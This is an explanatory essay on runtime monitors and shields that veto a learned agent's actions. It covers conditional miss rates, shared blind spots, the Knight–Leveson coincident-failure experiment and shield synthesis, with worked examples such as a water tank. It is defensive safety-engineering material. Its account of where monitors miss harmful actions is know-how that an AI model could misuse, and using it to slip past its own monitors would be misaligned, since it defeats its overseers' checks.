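# Runtime monitors and shields for learned agents: how reliable a veto is when it shares the agent's blind spots

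## What a runtime veto is and what its reliability means

A runtime monitor is a component that judges what a learned agent is doing, or is about to do, while the system runs. A learned agent is any system that chooses actions by a rule it acquired from data, such as a robot arm, a driving system, or a language model that operates a computer. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others have a veto, the power to stop or replace an action before it takes effect. People usually add a veto because they can't verify a learning system's safety in advance. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the fact that nobody knows in advance what such a system will do. A veto moves the check to the moment of action. How much safety this adds depends on the share of the agent's own harmful actions that the monitor lets through, which an ordinary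 test set does not measure.

### The loop

Suppose a warehouse robot carries crates between shelves. Several times a second, its cameras deliver an observation, and a neural network turns it into a proposed action, such as "forward at 1.5 metres per second". Without a monitor, the motors carry out the proposal. A monitor checks it first and either passes it or substitutes another action, such as braking. The robot then moves, the cameras deliver a new observation, and the loop repeats. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robots, that each action changes both the environment and the observations available for later decisions. One wrongly passed action can therefore leave the robot with no good action available.

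The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a delivery drone in wind. When the drone is ordered north from a certain square, it moves north with probability p, and the wind carries it into a building with probability 1 − p.

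A policy is the rule that maps each state, or in practice each observation, to an action or to probabilities over actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward. A designer can subtract reward for collisions, which discourages them but doesn't rule them out. A veto keeps the safety rule separate from the reward. In its simplest form, it is a function of state and action that returns 1 for "pass" and 0 for "block". It can err by passing a harmful action (a miss) or blocking a harmless one (a false alarm).

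### Where the veto can act

In action masking, or pre-shielding, the monitor lists the permitted actions in each state, and the agent chooses from that list. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes masking a finite set of actions by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scaling up the others until they again sum to one. With masking, a miss is a harmful action left on the list. The drawback is that the monitor has to judge many actions at every step, although the agent will take only one.

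Post-shielding, or blocking after the agent has chosen, requires a verdict only on the chosen action. If the shield rejects that action, the system executes a random permitted action, one the designers fixed beforehand, or the permitted action closest to the proposal. Under the last option, the warehouse robot that proposed 1.5 metres per second might move at 0.8 instead.

The system can also temporarily hand full control from the agent to a fallback. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a decision block that detects an error and switches from a neural controller to a less capable, high-assurance one. This approach overlaps with replacing individual actions. Krasowski and colleagues count a failsafe controller as one way of replacing an action, and many safety filters in robotics combine the two approaches.

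### What a veto needs in order to work

A reliable veto needs a correct notion of harm. A shield is a veto that engineers compute from a formal model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. It can guarantee that the system never enters a state labelled "collision". But if the model labels a dangerous state as harmless, the guarantee offers no protection against that state, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges. In the warehouse, a rule against touching shelves does not stop a crate from sliding off the robot's back.

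A reliable veto needs enough information. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) considers a landing aircraft and vehicles on the ground, where the monitor receives only the vehicles' perceived positions, not their true ones. Even the paper's "ideal monitor" can therefore misjudge the risk. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a car sensor that detects dry road but gives the same reading for ice and for driving off the road, so further computation on that reading cannot distinguish the two.

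A monitor has to reach its verdict while safe intervention is still possible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that detecting an anomaly after that point achieves nothing. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) gave a simulated car's monitor the two seconds before each crash to detect the obstacle and brake. At the car's top speed of 50 km/h, it travels about 28 metres in that time. They counted a crash as the monitor's failure even when the monitor had detected the obstacle, which seems the right way to score a veto.

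The fallback must itself be safe. Hard braking, for example, can get a car hit from behind. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a supervisory layer for robots whose design halts everything if the layer crashes, rather than letting the robot continue unmonitored. The paper notes that halting may cause failures in time-critical work. Krasowski and colleagues give the condition that ensures a safe action is always available: every permitted action must lead only to safe states, and each of those states must offer at least one permitted action. By induction, a system that starts in such a state stays safe, provided that the model covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behavior.

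### The miss rate that counts

For a single step of the loop, elementary probability gives

P(harm) = P(agent proposes harm) × P(monitor misses, given that proposal).

The second factor is the conditional miss rate. The identity holds whether or not the two components fail independently, but it requires that the fallback work, so that a caught proposal does no damage. It also leaves out harm from false alarms.

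Suppose an agent proposes something harmful once in 1,000 steps, and the monitor misses 1% of the harmful examples in a test set. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one harm in 100,000 steps. But if the monitor misses half of the harmful actions this particular agent proposes, the actual rate is one in 2,000. If the agent takes one step per second, the estimate implies a harm about every 28 hours, but the actual rate is about one every 33 minutes. Without a monitor, there would be one about every 17 minutes.

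The same monitor can miss 1% of the harmful proposals in a test set and 50% of those a particular agent makes. People choose the cases in the test set, whereas the agent's harmful proposals result from its own weaknesses, and a monitor rarely misses all kinds of harm equally often. The supervisory layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* missed 38.7% of violations overall, but 75.2% of those that involved coming too close to a person. If a robot's remaining mistakes were all of that kind, the same monitor would have a conditional miss rate of about 75%. In general, the conditional miss rate is an average of the monitor's miss rates over all harmful situations, weighted by how often this agent gets into each of them, so it can change when the agent is retrained.

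Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*. A robot arm had to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, judged from a low frontal camera whether it had succeeded. In one typical failure, the "hover", the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. In a separate probe with 40 scenes, the judge accepted as successes none of the 160 hovers above the tray's rim but 148 of the 160 below it, where the rim can hide the gap under the cube. The researchers trained the policy on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the judge had no influence on it. The policy's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among the hovers that remained, the share below the rim rose from 31.3% to 52.6%, and the share that the judge accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%.

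This judge rated finished attempts and could not veto anything, the controller was a simple script with a few learned parameters, and the result comes from one combination of judge, task and camera. More than half of the rise also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller without selecting for success. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a monitor's conditional miss rate can change while the monitor stays fixed, but weaker evidence that improving the controller causes the change.

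Terrosi and colleagues had already found the effect with a monitor that could act. They tested a driving network at five stages of its training, running each version through 2,400 trips in the CARLA driving simulator, then replaying the trips with an emergency-braking monitor switched on. The table shows the results for their two best versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles, alongside the figures for the cube and the tray.

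| | Harmful actions or failures | Conditional miss rate | Harm or failure that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, untrained policy | 15.9% of attempts | 31.1% | 5.0% of attempts |
| Guan and colleagues, trained policy | 1.8% of attempts | 50.0% | 0.9% of attempts |
| Terrosi and colleagues, earlier driver | 0.69 crashes per km | 25% | 0.17 crashes per km |
| Terrosi and colleagues, later driver | 0.51 crashes per km | 40% | 0.20 crashes per km |

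In both studies the conditional miss rate rose by a factor of about 1.6, but the agents improved by different amounts. Hovers became roughly nine times rarer, which easily outweighed the weaker monitoring. The later driver would have caused only 26% fewer crashes on its own, and together with the monitor it crashed 18% more often than the earlier one. Terrosi and colleagues, whose car still drove very badly when they stopped training it, offer these numbers only as proof that improving a driver can make a monitored car crash more often, not as typical of real vehicles.

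It matters because the obvious shortcut in a safety case is to measure the two factors separately and multiply them, reusing the monitor's figure when the agent is updated. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory". Averaged over their traffic conditions, it would have underestimated the later driver's accident rate by 39%. They build on Popov and Strigini, who argued in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010) that a main program with a checker is hard to assess for the same reasons as several independently written programs that back each other up. Engineers first worked out formulas for coincident failure for such sets of programs.

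### What agent and monitor can share

A shared blind spot is a set of situations in which the agent tends to act harmfully and the monitor tends not to notice. The likeliest source is something that both components depend on:

- Training data. If nobody recorded a forklift reversing in dim light, neither network has learned what one looks like.
- Sensors. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it checks. Dirt on a lens then degrades both.
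- Representation, meaning the compressed internal description (the latent) that an encoder network makes of an observation. If a glass door and an open doorway come out as nearly the same numbers, everything that works from those numbers will treat them alike.
- The model of the environment. A planner and a shield that both assume dry floors will both get the braking distance wrong.
- The definition of harm. If the reward and the safety rule both omit falling crates, the agent has no reason to avoid them and the monitor has no ground for a block.

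Sharing any of these can raise the conditional miss rate, because one cause then produces both the harmful proposal and the failure to catch it. But sharing does not always raise it. *OGAM* (2026) monitors robot policies by reading the policy's own attention, meaning which object in the image the network draws on most. This monitor shares about as much with the policy as a monitor can, yet it detected 87–100% of failures while stopping 3–5% of successful runs. Most of its misses were cases in which the policy attended to the right object and then failed physically, so its attention looked normal.

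Separating the monitor from the agent does not guarantee that they fail independently either. The car's braking monitor used a laser scanner that the driving network did not have, and it contained no machine learning, yet its conditional miss rate rose from 25% to 40%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that monitoring be decorrelated from the techniques used in training, because the monitor is meant to catch what training failed to remove. It also favours letting monitors use every source of useful information, including the model's internals. These two recommendations conflict somewhat, and only measuring the monitor on the agent's own failures can show which matters more in a given system.

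### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those its builders used for training or calibration. For example, the warehouse gets a new floor coating that reflects the lamps, or the company starts to stock transparent crates. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Könighofer and colleagues note that some of these inputs can be detected because the network's predictions for them vary widely, while others produce stable predictions and pass undetected. Shift is a particular problem for a veto because it can affect the agent and the monitor at once, raising both factors of the identity.

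Under certain assumptions, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives an upper limit on the probability that a monitor raises no alarm when there is a fault. The limit is the miss rate chosen at calibration, plus a small correction for the finite amount of calibration data, plus the total variation distance between the calibration conditions and the conditions of use. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a monitor is calibrated to miss 5% of faults and the distance is 0.3, the limit is slightly above 35%. The true miss rate may be much lower, but the calibration no longer shows that it is. An update to the agent also shifts the distribution of the monitor's inputs, even if the environment stays the same.

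### Safe but useless

A monitor that blocks every action has a conditional miss rate of zero. It would keep a warehouse robot safe, provided that standing still is safe, but the robot would never move a crate. We therefore learn little about a veto from its miss rate alone. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the safety that a monitor adds, the hazard that remains despite it, and how much it reduces the system's availability.

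Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so fewer misses usually mean more false alarms. In one of the settings that Guan and colleagues tested, a very strict threshold kept only about a third of the genuine successes. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many needless stops, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. In 100,000 steps, the robot from the example above proposes about 100 harmful actions and 99,900 harmless ones. A false alarm rate of 1% produces 999 needless stops, about ten for every harmful action proposed.

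## Independently written programs that failed together: the Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the result that most of them produce. Computer scientists proposed the method in the late 1970s as a defence against bugs. A second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first, but a second team may make different mistakes. The hope behind adding a monitor to an agent is similar, and it also depends on how often both components fail in the same situation.

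Advocates of the method assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independence implies that two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some concluded that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg. If the railway's two programs disagreed, the signals turned red, which is a veto with a fallback. The method is attracting interest again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to produce many versions of a program with language models, whose errors may also coincide.

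### The experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. In their experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. Given simulated radar data, the program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined them by rules that varied with the input. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, including the launch decision.

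The programmers were graduate students and advanced undergraduates, most of whom had only a few months of work experience. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The 200 inputs differed from program to program, so that the test would not remove the same bugs from all of them.

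Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years of operation.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, only about 127 inputs would have caused more than one to fail.

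To test whether chance could explain the gap, let n be the number of inputs, K the number that defeated at least two programs, and P the probability that at least two independent programs would fail on the same input. Under independence, K has mean nP and variance nP(1 − P), so the quantity

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

gives the distance between the observed and the expected count in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51.

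Dependence varied widely between pairs of programs. The table below shows five pairs that illustrate the range, with a Virginia program standing in for the agent and an Irvine program for its monitor. The percentages are calculated from the published failure counts.

| Virginia program (failures per million inputs) | Irvine program | Irvine program's failure rate on all inputs | Its failure rate where the Virginia program failed |
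|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 | 0.09% | 100% |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 14 | 0.14% | 100% |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 20 | 0.09% | 14% |
| No. 6 (1,149) | No. 22 | 0.97% | 1.3% |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 24 | 0.03% | 0% |

Program 20 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, but those failures included all 323 inputs on which program 8 failed. Students on opposite sides of the country had written the two programs. A test set would not have revealed this overlap. The least reliable program, number 22, would have made a better partner for program 8, because it failed on only 36 of those 323 inputs. Of the 162 possible pairs of a Virginia and an Irvine program, 126 never failed together, although often because one of the two rarely failed. Two programs that fail on the same input may also produce different wrong results, in which case comparing them would still reveal an error.

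Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but not with limited numerical precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

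### The objections

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their tone is irritated, but they are careful about what the experiment had established.

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually. Knight and Leveson had prescribed no development method, and 200 acceptance tests are far too few for software on which lives depend. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published description of N-version programming, and that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, against 27% in an earlier experiment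 by Kelly. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, since Kelly might have picked difficult inputs. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. That is plausible, because most people who write tests will overlook the cases that most programmers overlook.

Avizienis and Lyu also said that their own experiment had come out differently. They had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six versions of a flight-control program before acceptance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a count of identical faults does not give the rate of joint failure. Programs can fail together because of quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, if the same inputs trigger them. Knight and Leveson also found no sign in the published papers that anyone had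 tested those six programs for independence. NASA did run such a test, using 921,000 inputs on 20 programs from four universities, with a development method close to the one used at UCLA. The team, which included Kelly, also rejected independence. I think this leaves the critics with little support on the narrow statistical question.

Joseph raised a different point, which matters more for vetoes. A voter passes on a wrong result only if most versions produce the same wrong result, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions failed in any way. They answered that a system that produces no usable result has also failed, and that voting separately on each of the 241 results had not changed their figures. Producing no usable result is surely a failure for an interceptor that has to launch. But Joseph's distinction holds for a veto with a safe fallback, because a disagreement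 that triggers the fallback does no damage beyond the interruption.

Neither side disputed that extra versions can help. The average group of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one. But these are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

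### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee had already published the explanation when the journal paper appeared. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed that programs can be expected to fail together even if their programmers have no contact. Suppose we draw a program at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on input x. If we draw two programs separately, they fail independently on any particular input x, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

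In use, the input varies too. The probability of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[θ])². The variance is added to this and can't be negative. It is zero only if θ is the same for practically all inputs, meaning they are all equally hard.

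Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million we would get by assuming independence and multiplying the two failure rates. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

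Good programs therefore need not fail independently. The excellent programs in the example badly violate the independence assumption, which programs that fail on 40% of all inputs would satisfy if every input were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting. In one of their examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Five versions would be enough to get below one failure in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 are needed under the model. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding versions makes a majority vote on that input more likely to fail.

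An exact copy is the limiting case because it fails on the same inputs as the original. The joint failure rate then equals the failure rate of one unit, and the copy gives no protection against design faults. This happened on Ariane flight V88, the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which track its motion and orientation. Both ran software written for Ariane 4, on whose trajectory the fault had been harmless. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity early in its flight, and a number that the software calculated from it became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The specification required a unit to shut down after such an error. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, when a healthy backup can take over, but the backup was running the same program on the same flight and shut down as well. The main computer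 then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both programs come from the same population, so what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), dropped this condition. Managers can require two teams to use different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the variance gives way to a covariance:

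P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that each method has its own set of hard inputs, again 1% of the total with θ = 0.1. If the two sets coincide, both programs fail on one input in 10,000, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, both fail on one in 20,000, still 50 times the independent estimate. The rate falls to that estimate only when the overlap is down to 1% of A's hard inputs, the amount expected by chance, and if the sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together.

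So moderate diversity is useful, but it doesn't come close to justifying multiplying failure rates. Negative covariance is possible in principle, and Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but a positive one in the Knight–Leveson data. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They also warn that if method B is very different from A but produces much worse programs, a pair from A and B may fail together more often than two programs from A.

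### What this requires of an agent and its monitor

The same mathematics applies to a veto. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that an agent from a given training process proposes something harmful in situation x, and θ_M(x) the chance that a monitor from its own development process would let that proposal through. Dividing the Littlewood–Miller formula by E[θ_A] gives the conditional miss rate:

P(monitor misses, given a harmful proposal) = E[θ_M] + Cov(θ_A, θ_M) / E[θ_A].

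The first term is the average miss rate over all situations, which is roughly what a broad test set measures. The second is the penalty for shared difficulty. Its denominator is the agent's failure rate, so when the agent rarely fails, even a tiny covariance can dominate the result. In the example with one common set of hard inputs, the covariance is about 0.0001. Dividing it by an agent failure rate of 0.001 adds almost ten percentage points to a miss rate of 0.1%.

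The penalty vanishes only if situations that are difficult for the agent are no more difficult than average for the monitor. Separate teams, code and training runs do not ensure this. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard to see for almost any network that works from camera images, whoever trained it. The causes of difficulty must differ between the agent and the monitor, which may mean using a different kind of sensor, or a rule that does not depend on recognising the object. Even then the difference needs checking. Littlewood and colleagues point out that using equipment that measures different physical quantities reduces common sensor failures, but does not show that the programs that process the measurements have independent design faults.

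A monitor can be better placed than a second version of a program in two ways. First, its task may be much easier than the agent's, since checking that a path stays clear of a wall is easier than planning the path. θ_M can then be low everywhere, including where the agent often fails. Engineers may even argue that a monitor is so simple that it could be free of faults, and because that claim is about the monitor alone, it doesn't require assuming independence. Second, a monitor can err in the safe direction by blocking whatever it can't assess, as long as the resulting false alarms are tolerable.

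If operating conditions change so that the hard inputs in the example become ten times as common, each component fails ten times as often, and the two fail together ten times as often. The conditional miss rate stays at 10%, but the monitor misses ten times as many of the agent's failures. This case is mild because the change only makes existing hard situations more common. On V88, the new conditions triggered a fault that had previously had no effect.

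Both models describe averages over many programs that people might have written, but an operator has one agent and one monitor. For a specific pair, Littlewood and colleagues give a formula of the same form, in which each program's difficulty function is 1 on the inputs where it fails and 0 on the rest. The covariance in that formula could be anything from strongly positive to negative, as the table of program pairs illustrates, and an operator cannot infer it from how the two components were made.

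The remaining option is to test agent and monitor together, which takes far more tests than testing them separately. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and for one in 10,000 it takes about 46,000. If two components, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000, were known to be independent, some ten thousand tests would support a claim of one in a million. Without that knowledge, the same claim takes about 4.6 million tests of the pair. Flight-critical software must meet failure rates of around one in a billion per hour, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish independence at that level either. The requirements for a warehouse robot's veto are more modest, and a few hundred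 of the agent's own harmful proposals, collected in simulation or under supervision, would be enough to tell a conditional miss rate of 1% from one of 10%.

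## A shield computed from a model: the water tank and its successors

A shield makes such tests unnecessary only if its formal model matches the real environment. Engineers compute from the model which actions could lead to a violation, and prove that the shield blocks all of them. Within the model, the conditional miss rate is therefore zero for any agent, however badly it behaves and however often someone retrains it. Misses occur only where the model is wrong, so the real miss rate depends on how often the agent proposes harmful actions there.

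Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out the method for learning agents. Their running example, a hot water tank, is simple enough to check by hand.

### The water tank

The tank holds up to 100 litres. The energy its heater uses depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent has to learn when to open and close the inflow valve to save energy. It chooses "open" or "close" once a second. The engineers do know that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, none flows in while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times.

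The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues express this in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

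The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed in the next second to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them. Here the automaton must track the valve's position and whether the valve has held that position for one second, two, or at least three. If the valve switches too early or the water level leaves the permitted range, the automaton enters an error state.

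A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change. With the valve open, a level of 50 litres can become 50, 51 or 52 in the next second, but not 53. The abstraction leaves out probabilities and energy because neither affects safety here. It must allow every change the real tank can make, and may allow others.

### Solving the safety game

The two automata together define a game between the environment and the system. The environment picks each new water level from those the abstraction allows. The system picks the valve action and wins if the play never reaches the error state. Treating the environment as an opponent is a way to find actions that are safe under every permitted flow. The game of Alshiekh and colleagues has 602 states, which fits six valve conditions at each of 100 levels, plus two special states. These are the error state and one they call the "paradise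 state", which becomes important when the model is wrong.

The solution works backwards from the set of states that already violate the requirement. It adds every state in which, whatever the system does, the environment can respond with a move that leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the added states "dangerous". The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever.

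Whole litres are precise enough for the tank. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. It rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second when the valve is closed.

Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98. Closing it now would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could raise the level to 100. Both actions can end in the error state, so the first round adds the current state to the set. Now suppose the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96. The valve has to stay open, so a second later the tank could be in the state just added, with the level at 98 and the valve open for two seconds. The second round therefore adds the state with the level at 96 too. The same reasoning applies near the bottom of the tank, which can lose one litre per second while the valve is closed.

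| Levels added to the dangerous set | Valve open for 1 second | Valve open for 2 seconds | Valve closed for 1 second | Valve closed for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 98, 99 | 98, 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 96, 97 | none | 2 | none |
| Round 3 | none | none | none | none |

The third round adds no states, so the computation has reached its fixed point. The agent can enter these nine states from outside only by switching the valve, and it can always leave the valve where it is.

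The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level a second later is at most 95, which is still safe, but from 94 it can reach 96, which is dangerous. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. The same limit follows from the flow rates, since three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow add 6 litres and bring the level from 93 to 99. Closing the valve for three seconds can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level is at least 4. Both limits agree with those that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

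An alarm on the water level could not do this. One set at 98 litres might go off when the valve still has to stay open for another second.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it masks actions before the agent chooses, and post-posed if it blocks them afterward. Both kinds keep the system in the same winning region, so they offer the same safety, but they differ in what the agent learns.

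With a preemptive shield, the agent in effect learns in an environment without the unsafe actions. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that doesn't account for the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designers have to decide how to score a proposal that the shield replaced. They can penalise it or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent isn't penalised for unsafe proposals, and its final policy may well include them. Penalties aren't guaranteed to prevent them either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

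The guarantee is that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that the requirement holds at every step, during training and afterwards. It needs the following assumptions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process.
- The abstraction allows every sequence of events that can really happen.
- The shield's observations are correct and arrive before the decision.
- The formula excludes everything that counts as harm.
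- The system starts in the winning region.
- The shield is active at every step, and the equipment carries out the action that the shield passes.

Alshiekh and colleagues list the first two, and the rest are implicit in their construction. They also assume that the agent receives the shield's internal state as an input. They use this assumption to show that learning still converges, and the safety proof doesn't depend on it.

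They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, allowing the action would create a risk that no later action could remove. A vaguer abstraction is consistent with more environments, so the shield computed from it blocks more actions.

In their experiments, which included two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shielded agents never violated the requirement and often learned faster. This is good evidence that shielding is compatible with learning, but it hardly tests the assumptions. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen supply from the simulator's internal state, which gave it perfect readings that a shield on a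 real submarine would not have.

### Permitting a small risk

A demand for absolute safety can rule out every action. A delivery drone, for instance, can't exclude a collision with other aircraft that fly erratically. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model with transition probabilities and computes, for each action, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

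The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term r(s′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the agent chooses all its later actions purely for safety. It is 1 if s′ is unsafe. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky action.

In many systems, even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time, so engineers usually compute the risk over a limited number of steps. This makes the calculation practical, but it leaves out what happens after those steps, so the agent can reach a situation in which every action is risky.

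The calculation also assumes that the agent will act safely later, but the shield doesn't enforce this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a chain of four decisions. Each time, the agent can choose a harmless action A or an action B that leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The requirement limits the total risk to 0.1. At every decision, B followed only by A has a risk of exactly 0.1, so the shield permits B. An agent that always takes B ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

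The authors accept this drawback because a shield that considers earlier risks is harder to compute and blocks actions because of dangers that have already passed. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do consider earlier risks. Their shield keeps a "violation budget", the probability of a violation that is still allowed. In the example, taking B once would use up the whole budget. They prove that their shield excludes no policy that meets the requirement in their model, which answers at least part of the complaint about excessive caution.

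### Policies that depend on their shield

Computing the risk of every action in every state in advance can take a very long time. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute it during operation, and only for situations the agent may soon reach. They tested this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, and loses if it crashes into the other snake. A snake can turn only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield builds a small model of where both snakes could be when it reaches the next crossing and for some steps afterwards, and calculates the risk of each exit.

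On one map, even the slowest of 200 computations took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, although the time grew exponentially with the horizon. An earlier team had needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a comparable game with a horizon of 10.

A simple agent trained with a 15-step shield never lost a training game because of a collision. With the shield still on, it won 96 of 100 test games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

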